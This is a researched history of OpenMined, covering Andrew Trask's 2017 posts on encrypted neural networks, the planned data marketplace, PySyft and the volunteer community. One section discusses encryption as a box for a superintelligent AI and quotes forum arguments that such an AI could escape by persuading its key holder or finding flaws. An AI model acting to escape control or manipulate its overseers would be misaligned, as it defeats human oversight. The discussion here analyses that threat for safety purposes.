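# The founding of OpenMined: Andrew Trask, encrypted machine learning and a volunteer community, from 2017

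## The 2017 blog posts on encrypted neural networks that led to OpenMined

OpenMined is an open-source project that writes software for learning from data without copying or looking at it. It grew out of blog posts by Andrew Trask in 2017, was built by volunteers over Slack and GitHub, and is now a nonprofit foundation in the United States. In 2017 Trask was mainly a teacher: a blogger who explained neural networks with short programs, an instructor for the online school Udacity, and the author of *Grokking Deep Learning*, an introductory book. By 2018 Trask was a doctoral student at Oxford and was giving conference talks on OpenMined as a source of tools for "secure, privacy-preserving, value-aligned artificial intelligence". The 2017 posts pursued both aims in that phrase, keeping personal data private and keeping AI under control, by encrypting the neural network itself.

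### The techniques involved

A neural network consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed set of calculations that combine them with an input to produce a prediction. Training means showing the network examples, measuring how wrong each prediction is, and adjusting the weights slightly. A gradient is the set of small changes to the weights calculated from some data. Usually a company first gathers all the examples on its own machines. Federated learning instead sends the model to where the data is stored and returns only the updates, so a hospital could help train a model while keeping its patient records in the building.

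The hospital now holds a copy of somebody else's model, though, and the updates it returns can reveal something about the patients. Cryptography can help with both problems. Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate on encrypted numbers without reading them. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input secret. OpenMined's *Encrypted Deep Learning Classification with PyTorch & PySyft*, a later tutorial, does this by additive sharing. Suppose three computers count up to 99 and then start again at 0. They receive the number 3 as the shares 17, 48 and 38, which add up to 103, or 3 after wrapping round. They receive the number 5 as 61, 82 and 62. Each computer adds its two shares, and the results are 78, 30 and 0, which add up to 108, or 8 after wrapping round. Each computer holds only random-looking numbers, and the inputs stay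 secret unless all three pool their shares.

None of this stops the finished model from revealing information about its training data. OpenMined's *Towards privacy with RStudio* describes model inversion, an attack in which someone who can only query a model trains a second model to reconstruct some of the original training data. Differential privacy defends against this by adding measured noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

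### *Building Safe A.I.*

The work that led to OpenMined began with *Building Safe A.I.*, a tutorial that Trask published on 17 March 2017 under his blogging name, iamtrask (2017). Researchers had already combined neural networks with homomorphic encryption, but they encrypted the data. In CryptoNets, a well-known system of the time, a trained network takes encrypted inputs and returns encrypted predictions. Trask instead encrypted the network's weights and left the training data readable.

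A network can learn while encrypted because the error it learns from never has to be readable. A prediction made from encrypted weights is itself encrypted. Subtracting the right answer from it gives an encrypted error, which is used to compute encrypted changes to the weights. Whoever runs the training can carry out every step without finding out what the network predicts or whether it is improving.

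The catch is that the encryption allows only certain arithmetic. Addition and multiplication work directly, and subtraction is the addition of a negative. Trask counts division in as well, with a question mark, which is fair enough for dividing by a known number but not for dividing by an encrypted one. The real trouble is with functions like the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 and which the network needs in order to turn a raw score into something like a probability. Its formula contains an exponential. Trask replaces it with the first four terms of its Taylor series, a sum that needs only powers of the input and fixed fractions:

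$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48} + \frac{x^5}{480}$$

For an input of 1, the approximation gives 0.7313, where the true value is 0.7311. For 2, it gives 0.90 instead of 0.88. For 3, it gives 1.19, which is outside the range of 0 to 1. The method therefore works only while the network's internal scores stay small.

Trask then had to choose an encryption scheme. By his account, fully homomorphic schemes, which can run any computation, were far too slow to be practical, so he looked for a narrower, faster one. He thought the best candidates were YASHE and FV, and praised YASHE's support for decimal numbers. However, *An End-to-End Homomorphically Encrypted Neural Network* (2025) reports that the YASHE variant used in the first significant work in the field has no floating-point support and requires knowing the complexity of the calculation in advance. Trask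 chose a simpler scheme, from Zhou and Wornell's *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* (2014), so that readers could play with it, but warned that it was less advanced and possibly less secure.

### The encryption in small numbers

The scheme rests on one relation:

key × ciphertext = weight × message + noise

The ciphertext is the stored, encrypted number. The "weight" here is a fixed scaling factor and has nothing to do with the weights of a network. To decrypt, multiply the ciphertext by the key, divide by the weight and round to the nearest whole number. (The published formula also includes a multiple of a large modulus, which drops out on decryption.)

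With a key of 7 and a weight of 100, the message 3 can be stored as 43, because 7 × 43 = 301, which is 100 × 3 plus noise of 1. The message 5 can be stored as 72, because 7 × 72 = 504, which is 100 × 5 plus noise of 4. Someone without the key can add the stored numbers to get 115. The key holder then calculates 7 × 115 = 805, divides by 100 and rounds 8.05 to 8, which is 3 + 5. Someone without the key can also multiply a stored number by an unencrypted one. Doubling 43 gives 86, and 7 × 86 = 602, which decrypts to 6. An encrypted neural network does the same when it multiplies its encrypted network weights by unencrypted data.

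The noise makes the message hard to recover without the key. Zhou and Wornell show that adding ciphertexts also adds their noise, and that decryption is reliable only while the total noise stays below half the weight, which is 50 here. The sum of twelve copies of the stored 72 decrypts correctly to 60. With a thirteenth copy, the noise reaches 52, and the key holder reads 66 instead of 65. Training a network takes many operations in a row, so this limit is much more restrictive for training than for a single prediction.

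A one-number key is also insecure. Anybody who guesses that 43 stands for 3 can recover the key by dividing 300 by 43, which gives 6.98. The real scheme uses a matrix as its key and encrypts whole lists of numbers at once. It starts with the identity matrix as the key, which leaves every list unchanged, and then uses a second matrix to convert the list into a form that only the secret key can decrypt. This second matrix can serve as the public key because it can encrypt but not decrypt.

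Even at full size, the scheme had known weaknesses before Trask used it. In 2016, Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay described three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*. The most damaging one recovers the whole secret key if the attacker can submit ciphertexts and see them decrypted. In the toy version, decrypting the stored number 100 gives 7 × 100 / 100, which is the key. With the settings that Zhou and Wornell proposed, 128 such requests are enough, and Bogos and colleagues ran the attack and recovered the key.

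Trask's code is weaker still. The key-switching function printed in the post draws noise values between 0 and 1 and then cuts off the decimals, which always leaves zero. Without noise, anyone who holds the public key can work out the secret key by subtraction and division. The missing noise may also help explain how the demonstration got through a thousand training examples without noise swamping the weights. The code demonstrates encrypted arithmetic but does not protect anything, which is acceptable in a tutorial where Trask describes the code as toy-like.

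### What the demonstration achieved

In the first demonstration, Trask trained a small encrypted network to compute the XOR function, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The encryption scheme stores only whole numbers, so he multiplied every decimal by a factor such as 1,000 and later divided by the same factor. XOR is a standard first exercise, and success with it shows little except that the parts work together.

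The second, more realistic task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing would be right about half the time. The network's running accuracy rose from about 65% after the first hundred reviews to 75.6% after 1,042. This was measured during training, not on reviews held back for a test. The network processed roughly two reviews a second, so a single pass through the full set of some 24,000 would have taken around three and a half hours. The program also decrypted each prediction as it went so that Trask could watch, but an outside party training the network would not have been able to see the decrypted predictions.

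An encrypted network could learn slowly on a small problem. Trask admitted that some of the operations were surprisingly inefficient, and he hoped the post would lead cryptographers to design schemes better suited to deep learning.

He also argued that encrypting the network has a practical advantage over encrypting the data. If people encrypt their data, everyone whose data goes into one model has to use the same key, which defeats the purpose when they do not trust each other. If the network is encrypted instead, its owner can send it to one person, who trains it on data that never leaves their possession. The owner then decrypts it, encrypts it again under a new key and sends it to the next person. Neither recipient can use the network or tell that they received the same one. This is close to federated learning, but with the model hidden from the people who train it. OpenMined's first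 plan, to pay people for training models on their own data, grew out of this idea.

### The key as a restraint on AI

Trask opens with the fear that a very powerful AI might harm humanity, and he offers encryption as a potential technical solution rather than mainly as a privacy tool. He argues that an AI can affect the world only through its outputs, and that nobody can read an encrypted network's outputs without the secret key. A network could therefore become intelligent enough to cure cancer while a human decided whether to release each answer. The human would not have to understand the network or trust it. If nobody acted, the outputs would stay encrypted, which is a better default than most proposals for controlling AI can offer.

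Commenters on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubted that encryption would make such an AI safe. In the thread on *Building Safe A.I*, one commenter liked the demonstration but thought it did not solve the control problem, because nobody would be able to reason about what a superintelligent neural network was trying to achieve. The commenter also thought that encrypting its answers would not help, since a superintelligence would probably escape anyway, either by persuading the key holder to release it or by some route nobody had foreseen. Another replied that encryption might contain an AI with poor social skills, as long as it could not break the encryption itself, but conceded that someone might be foolish enough to hand over the key unasked. The objection in a separate comment was that an AI might pursue goals other than what people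 want, and hiding its outputs would not change those goals.

The persuasion objection is the hardest to answer, because the system is useful only when somebody reads its answers.

*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a later LessWrong post, builds on Trask's. In the discussion below it, the author estimates that 65,536 bits of decrypted output would come to about 8,000 characters of text, more than enough to talk someone into opening the box. The author still thinks a box is better than no box, but gives a superintelligence about a 95% chance of finding a flaw even in one that thousands of cryptographers had approved. Reading answers carries a second danger with the scheme Trask used, because whoever runs the encrypted network chooses which numbers go to the key holder. Anyone who can choose ciphertexts and see them decrypted has the access needed for the key-recovery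 attack.

Trask also wrote that, to an encrypted AI, the whole outside world is encrypted too. One commenter in the thread added that an AI that cannot read its own sensors cannot tell which actions serve its goals. But a homomorphically encrypted network computes the same function of its inputs as an unencrypted one, apart from rounding and approximation, and in Trask's design those inputs are plain data. The encryption hides the computation from people watching the network, but there is little reason to think it prevents the network from using information about the outside world.

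Another reply in the thread was that the critics had missed the point, because the aim was to stop bad actors from altering an AI before it became powerful. Trask does put protection from theft first in his summary, and that part of his case is strong if the encryption scheme is sound. The case for protection from tampering is weaker, because anyone can add to or multiply a homomorphic ciphertext without reading it, and so can spoil a network they cannot steal. But the reply is too generous to the post, since Trask also listed "Controlled Superintelligence" among the applications, and the objections to that still apply.

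### *Safe Crime Detection*

In his second post, *Safe crime detection*, published on 5 June 2017, Trask (2017) turned from restraining machines to restraining governments. He proposed surveillance that would invade the privacy only of criminals and terrorists. The police would send out an encrypted detector instead of collecting everyone's messages. The prototype used a set of spam emails as a stand-in for crime.

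n1analytics' *Distributed machine learning and partially homomorphic encryption (part 2)* (2017), published that August, describes a spam filter that shows how such a detector works. It credits a Trask post as its inspiration but doesn't say which. Alice trains the filter on 500 of her own emails, giving each of nearly 8,000 words a number for how strongly it suggests spam. She encrypts those numbers and sends them to Bob. For each of his emails, Bob multiplies the encrypted numbers by his word counts, adds them up and returns the encrypted total. Alice decrypts it, and its sign tells her whether the email is spam. She never sees the email, and Bob doesn't learn the filter's numbers or the result. The filter made the same number of mistakes with encryption as without it. It is a far more practical use of encryption than the March demonstration because it needs only addition and multiplication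 by unencrypted numbers, which avoids the problems with the sigmoid and long training runs.

Heston (2019), in *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*, likened the idea to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can pick out a dangerous bag without anyone looking inside the others. Heston was enthusiastic but thought the approach would reduce transparency, because outsiders have trouble finding out that a hidden algorithm is biased or wrong.

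A worse problem is that citizens cannot read an encrypted detector, so they cannot check that it looks only for crime. In *Privacy-preserving Surveillance Methods using Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2020 paper, Bowditch, Abramson and colleagues trained a detector for tweets supporting the Islamic State group and imagined a government installing it, encrypted, on every citizen's phone. A high score would justify a warrant. They concede that the government could slip in an encrypted function that returns the message itself, but they assume that regulations and distrust of its own staff would leave it with no wish to do so. That assumption defeats most of the purpose of the encryption, because the privacy of the innocent then depends on trusting the agency, or on an outside inspector whom both sides accept.

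### Dating the founding

People were building on the idea before OpenMined had much public presence. In *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, published a month after the March post, Dahl (2017) reworked the idea with secure multi-party computation, training small networks across three computers assumed not to collude. The March post mentions OpenMined and PySyft, its main software library, but Trask marked that line as a later edit, so it isn't evidence that the project existed in March. The idea therefore dates from March 2017, but the project dates from that summer, when the June post was followed by an event in Toronto in July and the first press coverage in August.

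## The first aim: paying people to train encrypted models, and the move to a software library

OpenMined's first plan was a marketplace where people would earn money by training encrypted models on their own data. IBTimes UK's *OpenMined*, an article based on a 2017 interview with Trask, makes the case for it. The article starts with the usual need to gather training data in one place. A healthcare start-up, for example, buys MRI scans, trains a model on them and sells the use of the model back to hospitals. The data came from patients, but the start-up owns the trained model and keeps the income.

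Trask's idea from March was to send an encrypted model to the data, so that people could keep their data and rent out access to it repeatedly. He hoped the payments might one day resemble a universal basic income.

The argument is most convincing for data that nobody currently shares. Trask pointed out that American patients have a right to their records from any healthcare provider, so a patient could combine records that competing hospitals refuse to give each other. Private training might also allow models that predict the return of a mental illness or the risk of suicide, which need data that few people would willingly upload. OpenMined still reasons this way. Its *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control* argues that hospitals and banks withhold data because sharing it means losing control of it for good, along with any future value.

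IBTimes UK contrasted OpenMined with other new projects. Ocean was a marketplace for data, where sellers had to give up control of what they sold. Numerai and SingularityNET were marketplaces for models, on the theory that a model useful to one buyer would be useful to another. OpenMined would be a "Gradient Marketplace". A gradient fits only the model it was calculated from, at that stage of its training, so it has one possible buyer. IBTimes UK was therefore too generous in calling gradients the most liquid form of intelligence.

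Many blockchain projects in 2017 raised money through an initial coin offering, or ICO, selling newly created digital tokens to the public, who often bought them hoping the price would rise. Trask said OpenMined had no plan to do this and had not started out with blockchain in mind. He wanted to use a blockchain because the project hoped to gather what he called the most valuable digital asset ever, and he thought no single organisation, including OpenMined, should control it.

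### From a request to a payout

OpenMined's *Documentation* from 2017 describes a system with four main parts. Sonar is a smart contract (a program stored and run on a blockchain) that holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules. Capsule creates and keeps the encryption keys. A Mine is one person's data store, on a phone, a computer or a private cloud server. Syft is the library of neural networks that a Mine can train in encrypted form.

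A data scientist who wants a model goes through these steps:

1. The data scientist opens a campaign on Sonar and puts up a bounty. The request describes the data wanted (a user's tweets, say), the output wanted (suggested hashtags), the model's starting accuracy and the target accuracy.
2. Capsule generates a pair of keys. Sonar publishes the encrypted model with the public key, and Capsule keeps the private key. The model is too big to put on a blockchain, so Sonar stores only a pointer to a copy on IPFS, a file-sharing network.
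3. Mines check Sonar for models that suit their data. Sonar has no list of Mines, so it cannot contact them first. A Mine downloads the model, trains it and uploads the encrypted gradient.
4. A test on the data scientist's own validation data shows how much the gradient improved the model.
5. When training ends, Capsule decrypts the model and delivers it to the data scientist, and the Mines receive their shares of the bounty.

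The payment rule is a single formula:

$$\text{payment} = \frac{\text{accuracy gained}}{\text{target accuracy}} \times \text{bounty}$$

In OpenMined's example, the bounty is $1,000 and the target accuracy is 80%. A Mine that raises accuracy by 2 percentage points earns 2/80 of the bounty, or $25.

The rule pays for improvement, so people who join early can earn much more than those who join later. Suppose the bounty and target are the same, and the model starts at 0%. The first Mine raises accuracy to 50% and earns $625. A later Mine has equally good data, but the model has already learned most of what that data could teach it, so the Mine adds only 5 points and earns $62.50. OpenMined presented this as an incentive to start early and expected the first people with Mines to gain the most, "as is commonly the case with distributed blockchains". The incentive may speed up training, but the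 payments would fall far short of a basic income. Someone whose data closely resembles everybody else's would earn next to nothing, and a $1,000 bounty split among a thousand people is at most a dollar each.

The formula also works badly when a model's accuracy starts above zero. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% would earn the Mines 30/80 of the bounty, or $375, and the documentation has no rule for the other $625.

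A more basic problem is that the bounty is paid only once. IBTimes UK described two goals for OpenMined: people could train a model without revealing their data, and they would keep ownership of the model and a share of its income. The documented system addresses only the first goal. The data scientist gets a decrypted model and can sell its use indefinitely, while the people who trained it receive nothing beyond the bounty. Trask also imagined a second marketplace, where the blockchain would host a model trained by perhaps 50 people and pay its owner, but the 2017 workflow does not include it.

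### Weak points in the design

Everyone in the marketplace had to trust Capsule. According to a list of design questions and answers that anoff (2017) posted in August, only Capsule could decrypt anything, and only the smart contract could request decryption of particular values. Whoever ran Capsule could therefore steal every model or read every gradient, which was a lot of power for one key holder in a system meant to avoid central control. The documentation also describes Capsule as making its keys with PGP, a system that encrypts messages such as email but does not let anyone train a network on the encrypted numbers. The demonstration code instead used phe, a homomorphic encryption library.

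A gradient can reveal the data used to compute it. A single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The gradient for each weight is the matching input multiplied by an error term, and the gradient for the bias is the error term alone. Suppose a patient's two measurements are 3 and 5, and the error term is 0.2. The gradients are then 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third and get back 3 and 5. Averaging over many patients makes individual values harder to recover, but data can still leak. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) re-examined an earlier system for shared training and pointed out that it could leak people's data to a server that followed all the rules and merely studied what it received. They encrypted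 the gradients so that the server could not read them, and reported no loss of accuracy.

OpenMined's design already had this protection against outsiders, because a network with encrypted weights produces encrypted gradients, but it had none against Capsule. It also offered little protection when only one Mine took part, since the data scientist could subtract the starting weights from the finished ones to get that Mine's entire contribution.

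Encryption created another risk for the people doing the training. In October 2017 gdmacmillan pointed out in *OpenMined Introduction* that a company could design a model to reconstruct their data, and that they could not detect this because the model was encrypted. The suggested remedy was for the smart contract to publish a specification of each model so that people could choose which to accept. However, the specification would contain only the company's own description of the model, and people could not check it against the encrypted weights. Citizens would face the same problem with an encrypted crime detector.

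Buyers had reason to worry too. One question on anoff's list was whether someone could scrape a website and pass off many people's data as their own to collect more of the bounty. The answer was that data scientists might choose to pay verified profiles more. But according to another answer, miners would not be identifiable, and it is hard to see how a marketplace could then verify them.

Homomorphic encryption is also slow. Trask told IBTimes UK that it suited small models, such as logistic regression on tables of data, which he thought were what most data scientists used. For large models he proposed secure multi-party computation, which replaces much of the heavy calculation with network traffic. He expected to limit that traffic by splitting the secrets among very few participants. This approach addresses the speed problem well and could also have removed the need for a single key holder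 like Capsule, but a small group can collude more easily.

Trask thought the biggest hurdle was persuading consumers to gather their data and take part, rather than the technology. The software never got far enough to test this. OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client* was a working proof of concept, but it ran on a simulated Ethereum blockchain in a single computer's memory. OpenMined warned in the instructions for Sonar that restarting the program would wipe every transaction.

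### From the marketplace to Unity and PyTorch

On 10 December 2017 OpenMined archived one of its two programs for running a Mine. The notice in OpenMined's *mine.js* cites "changes in strategy and roadmap" and directs contributors to PySyft and a new main program.

The new program used Unity, an engine for making video games. Unity suited a plan in which ordinary people would do the training, though it was an odd choice for a machine learning library. Towards Data Science's *How OpenMined uses your idle consoles to train the next generation* explains that deep learning software mostly relied on graphics chips compatible with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and that most families did not own such a chip. Unity could translate the same code for almost any graphics chip, including those in phones, older laptops and games consoles. An Xbox One X had roughly the power of a good graphics card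 and sat idle for most of the day.

The Unity version was awkward to use. By default the program paused whenever its window was not active, so when a data scientist clicked over to a notebook to type a command, the notebook stopped working. OpenMined's instructions for the Unity application included a fix among the troubleshooting tips. The "Marketplace Mechanics" section of the same instructions contains only the word "TODO". Volunteers also had to write basic mathematical operations that established deep learning libraries already provided.

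The marketplace disappeared gradually. The roadmap that Trask was to present at a hackathon in February 2018 still included Sonar, for payment and reputation, alongside Unity, Syft and Grid, a system for distributed computing. Epicenter's *OpenMined*, a blockchain podcast interview with Trask, also presented the project as a platform that would reward users for training models.

By the end of 2018, the main product was a Python library built on PyTorch, a free deep learning library that many researchers already used. OpenMined had described the early version as a *Homomorphically Encrypted Deep Learning Library*. Its later *Deep Learning → Federated Learning in 10 Lines of PyTorch + PySyft* described PySyft as "the first open-source Federated Learning framework". The intended user also changed, from a member of the public with data to sell to a programmer who wanted to train a model without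 collecting data.

### The 2018 PySyft paper

Ryffel, Trask and colleagues set out the new design in *A generic framework for privacy preserving deep learning* (2018). PyTorch stores data and weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers. PySyft attaches a chain of extra objects to each tensor, and every command passes along the chain. When a programmer sends a tensor to another machine, the numbers go there and the programmer keeps a pointer, which records who holds them and where. Adding two pointers makes the remote machine add the numbers they point to. The programmer can therefore write almost ordinary PyTorch code for data held on another machine.

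Other links in the chain add protection. One turns decimals into whole numbers, much as Trask had done in the March demonstration, so that several machines can hold secret shares of them. Secure multi-party computation also required changes to the networks, because some standard operations are hard to do on shares. For example, PySyft replaced one common function with an approximation of the sigmoid. For differential privacy, each remote machine limits the size of its gradients and adds random noise before returning them.

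Ryffel and colleagues tested the library on two small, standard datasets. Boston Housing contains house prices, and Pima Indian Diabetes contains eight measurements on each of 768 people, used to predict who has diabetes. Ten passes through the housing data took 0.22 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and 10.1 seconds, 46 times as long, in PySyft with simulated remote machines. They took 14.6 seconds with machines that communicated through browser connections, and 15.3 seconds with simulated machines and differential privacy. The timings don't include secure multi-party computation, so the slowdown came from PySyft itself, not from cryptography. All the "remote" machines were on one computer, so real networks would have added delays.

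The accuracy results depend on a number called ε, which sets the strength of differential privacy. Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any given result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure, which was 1 in 100,000 here. A lower ε means more noise and better privacy.

| ε | Largest multiple (e^ε) | Housing: mean squared error | Diabetes: accuracy |
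|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.4 | 60.6% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 29.2 | 64.2% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 28.5 | 66.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 28.6 | 67.1% |
| No differential privacy | No limit | 23.7 | 70.3% |

The housing results are respectable. Prices in that dataset are in thousands of dollars, so the typical error rose from about $4,900 without differential privacy to about $5,400 with the strictest setting. The diabetes results are much worse than they look. About 65% of the people in that dataset did not have diabetes, so a program that always answered "no" would be right that often. The model did worse than that at the two strictest settings. At an ε of 4 it did about two percentage points better, but one person's record could then make a result up to 55 times more likely, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Noise reduces accuracy less in larger datasets, and this one has only 768 people.

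Ryffel and colleagues called PySyft "the first reliable, general framework" of its kind. It was general in that a programmer could combine federated learning, secret sharing and noise in one familiar tool. But it is harder to accept that it was reliable, because the researchers also acknowledged that the library did not ensure participants behaved honestly, and that a malicious one might corrupt the data or the model undetected.

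### Outside criticism and later versions

Rodríguez-Barroso, Stipcich and colleagues (2020) were less favourable. In *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, they compared PySyft with several other tools while introducing their own rival framework, from the Spanish company Sherpa.ai. They liked PySyft's tutorials, its support for both PyTorch and TensorFlow, and how easy it was to test a complicated network on one machine. But they found no built-in way to combine the updates from different participants, a central step in federated learning, and judged that only experts could assemble a working system. They also wrote that OpenMined's website advertised many differential privacy methods that were "nowhere to be found" in the software.

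Sherpa.ai had an interest in finding faults, and some of those it reported are surprising. Its reviewers could not find differential privacy or federated averaging, the usual way to combine updates, in the library as it stood in May 2020. Contributors had evidently written code for both, since the 2018 paper reports results with differential privacy and thanks a volunteer for work on federated averaging. The reviewers' most serious point does not depend on their judgement, because they were quoting OpenMined's own notice to users: "Do NOT use this code to protect data". Three years after the first blog post, PySyft was a tool for learning about private machine learning and experimenting with it, and its makers did not consider it safe for real private data.

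OpenMined later dropped that version. In a November 2021 notice in *What is Federated Learning?*, it warned that code written for the older PySyft was unlikely to work and promised a replacement for practical use. In the current software, described in OpenMined's *PySyft* and *PySyft v2*, a researcher writes code using mock data, which has the structure of the real dataset but made-up values, and submits the code to the data owner. The owner reviews the code, runs it on the real data if acceptable, and releases the result.

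OpenMined has also returned to the idea of payment, mainly for publishers and institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) records a recommended grant of $1,661,750 for a proof of concept in which news organisations and other data providers keep their content and are paid for each query. OpenMined's *Protocol for Collective Intelligence* offers software that lets owners set their own prices, and its *The Rights and Attribution Layer for AI* promises publishers royalties when AI systems use their work. Charging per query avoids the hardest parts of the 2017 scheme, since nobody has to measure what a gradient was worth, and providers can keep earning as long as people ask questions.

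## How the volunteers organised on Slack and GitHub

Volunteers who mostly met online wrote OpenMined's early software. In its 2017 documentation, OpenMined described itself as an "unincorporated, volunteer-only open source project". It had no staff to hand out tasks, so the volunteers organised the work on Slack, a chat service with separate channels for different subjects, and GitHub, which stores code in folders called repositories and records every change.

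### Joining and contributing

Newcomers usually started on Slack, which anyone could join through an invitation link. The documentation directed first-timers to a quick start guide and everyone else to the contribution guidelines. OpenMined posted its public meetings to a folder on GitHub, where people could catch up on discussions they had missed.

Work on the code often began with an issue, GitHub's name for a note about a bug or a missing feature. A volunteer chose an issue, changed a copy of the code and submitted a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. Other contributors reviewed the change before accepting it. Strangers could therefore start work without asking permission, and a bad change would take up some of a reviewer's time but would not normally reach users.

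Marianne Monteiro, a computer science graduate in Brazil who had never used PyTorch, told OpenMined (2019) about following the PySyft tutorials and sending in corrections to their typos. Making these small fixes taught Monteiro how to set up the software and get a change through review, and Monteiro then worked on larger features.

In *Why OpenMined is Becoming a Role Model for Open-Source Projects*, an admiring account of the community's first months, Yin (2017) counted 1,259 Slack members in October 2017 and 58 contributors to 19 repositories. Everyone worked on what interested them most, and some people did design and communications instead of software. Yin found OpenMined much warmer than other online communities because members welcomed each newcomer, answered questions quickly and celebrated every closed pull request. The article was also a recruitment pitch, so it is better evidence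 of what people enjoyed than of how well the work was going.

OpenMined had only about three contributors per repository, although one person could work on several. Even so, the volunteers were building two versions of the program for running a Mine, one in Python and one in JavaScript, with what the documentation called "identical functionality". This kind of duplication happens easily when people choose their own work.

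Volunteers could also find it hard to keep up. Théo Ryffel, lead author of the 2018 PySyft paper, told OpenMined (2019) that joining had been "tough". Ryffel would spend a day studying a repository and find it empty the next morning. Tutorials helped, but Ryffel still thought newcomers could easily get lost, and advised them to bring their own project so they would discover which features were missing. Another contributor, interviewed by OpenMined (2022), had worked alone at first for fear of bothering people with questions.

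### The hackathons of early 2018

On 13 January 2018 the volunteers held a hackathon. Nuit Blanche (2018), a technical blog, announced gatherings in over 20 cities and a worldwide video call for everyone else. Participants had to join Slack and ask their city's organiser there when and where to meet. For cities without a venue, the suggested backup was Starbucks, which usually had fast wifi and big tables. Participants also had to install Unity, the game engine OpenMined's software then used, and follow instructions on GitHub to set up PySyft and the main program.

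Members gave live video tutorials at noon in London, noon on the US east coast and noon on the west coast. There were three projects:

- Beginners found a new dataset and trained a neural network on it.
- Intermediate programmers added a feature to the library's tensors.
- Advanced programmers chose a neural network and made it run faster.

The beginners' project taught people to use the software, while the other two could improve it.

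A second hackathon followed on 16–18 February. The event page from OpenMined (2018) lists 22 cities, from Ann Arbor to Zug, nearly all with a named organiser and a Slack channel. However, 16 had not yet set a day, and New York had no organiser. Trask was the contact for both London and Oxford. People in many countries were willing to put their names down, but some of these meetings may never have taken place.

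### Morten Dahl's work on private images

Morten Dahl, one of the organisers in Paris, had published a version of Trask's idea using secure multi-party computation in April 2017. The Nuit Blanche blogger had first heard of OpenMined from a talk Dahl gave at a Paris meetup. In September 2017 Dahl published a long post on training an image-recognition network without anyone seeing the images, and thanked Trask and the OpenMined community for inspiration and discussions. His motivating example was a skin cancer detector, since more people might contribute photos to train it if nobody could look at them.

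In Dahl's design, two servers hold secret shares of the images and of the network. Adding shared numbers is easy, but multiplying them takes a trick. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and ignore the wrapping round that real systems use. A third party picks two random masks, say 10 and 20, and gives the servers shares of 10, 20 and their product, 200. The servers subtract the masks from the secrets and reveal the results, −7 and −15. They can then calculate:

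$$3 \times 5 = (-7)(-15) + (-7)(20) + (10)(-15) + 200 = 15$$

The masks and their product stay in shares throughout, and so does the answer. Neither server learns the 3 or the 5.

The servers have to send each other masked numbers for every multiplication, which is slow. An image-recognition network uses each number many times, so Dahl had the servers mask and send it only once. For the network's first layer, this cut the traffic for a batch of 32 images from 55 megabytes to about 200 kilobytes.

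Dahl also reduced the amount of private training. The network first learned general features from images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, which Dahl treated as public. Then only its final layers had to learn from the "private" digits 5 to 9. In simulations without encryption, this reduced the training from 25 passes through the data to 5.

Dahl acknowledged that the design still leaked information. One step was awkward to calculate on shares, so one server saw the network's guesses about each training image. Shuffling the guesses would hide which diagnosis each one belonged to, but this might not help much if healthy patients usually produced one confident guess and sick patients produced several weak ones. The design also assumed that the two servers followed the rules and did not collude.

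Dahl published the post on a personal website, so a count of contributors to OpenMined's repositories would miss it.

### Teams for teaching, events and writing

By about 2020 joining had become more organised. An OpenMined guide explained that Slack channels had prefixes such as "lib_" for software libraries and "edu_" for learning. Newcomers could ask for a mentor, who would help them until they joined a team. Developers tagged easy tasks on GitHub as "good first issues".

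Several of the new teams did little or no programming. The Learning Team ran training courses, and OpenMined recruited volunteers for it to lead study groups, answer questions and keep learners engaged. When the pandemic stopped in-person meetings, OpenMined set up an Events Team to run online meetups and monthly sessions on research papers. An Operations Team supported the other teams. In its *Operations Team Application*, OpenMined asked volunteers for a CV and offered them work on processes and documentation.

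The Writing Team used GitHub much as the programmers did. According to instructions from OpenMined (2020), a volunteer claimed an idea for a blog post by assigning it to themselves, asked on Slack for an editor, and then published the finished post. OpenMined advised writers to add a photo and a short biography, since some posts had attracted a lot of attention. In *Interview with Deep Learning Researcher and Leader of OpenMined* (Bhutani, 2018), Trask called high-quality blogging the secret to getting into the deep learning community.

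OpenMined also had a research programme, which it described as a matchmaking service. The programme would pair engineers who wanted to become researchers with researchers who had more ideas than time, and OpenMined expected them to share authorship of any papers.

Volunteers had to meet stricter requirements to work on the most important code. In OpenMined's *Apply to Join the Syft Core Team* (2020), Trask asked for at least ten hours a week, deep knowledge of neural networks and a pull request already merged into PySyft. The other development teams had turned to particular uses of the software, which left too few people working on the shared parts that all of them needed. The requirements were reasonable, because the shared code had to be maintained every week, which people who helped only when they had time could not reliably do.

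### How the membership grew

Membership grew more than ninefold in about four years. After Yin's count, the next figure comes from the post that launched OpenMined's blog (OpenMined, 2018). O'Reilly's *Andrew Trask* (2018), a conference speaker page, gives a figure for October 2018. Another comes from OpenMined's announcement of the research programme, which says the project had been going for 30 months. If the project began in the summer of 2017, the announcement dates from about January 2020. The last two figures come from Google Summer of Code's *Lowering the barrier of entry to privacy preserving technology* (2021), a page for student programmers, and the Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021), a grant record.

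| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 1,259 | Yin |
| By May 2018 | Over 2,300 | OpenMined |
| October 2018 | Over 3,000 | O'Reilly |
| About January 2020 | Over 7,000 | OpenMined |
| 2021 | Over 11,000 | Google Summer of Code |
| 2021 | Nearly 12,000 | Sloan Foundation |

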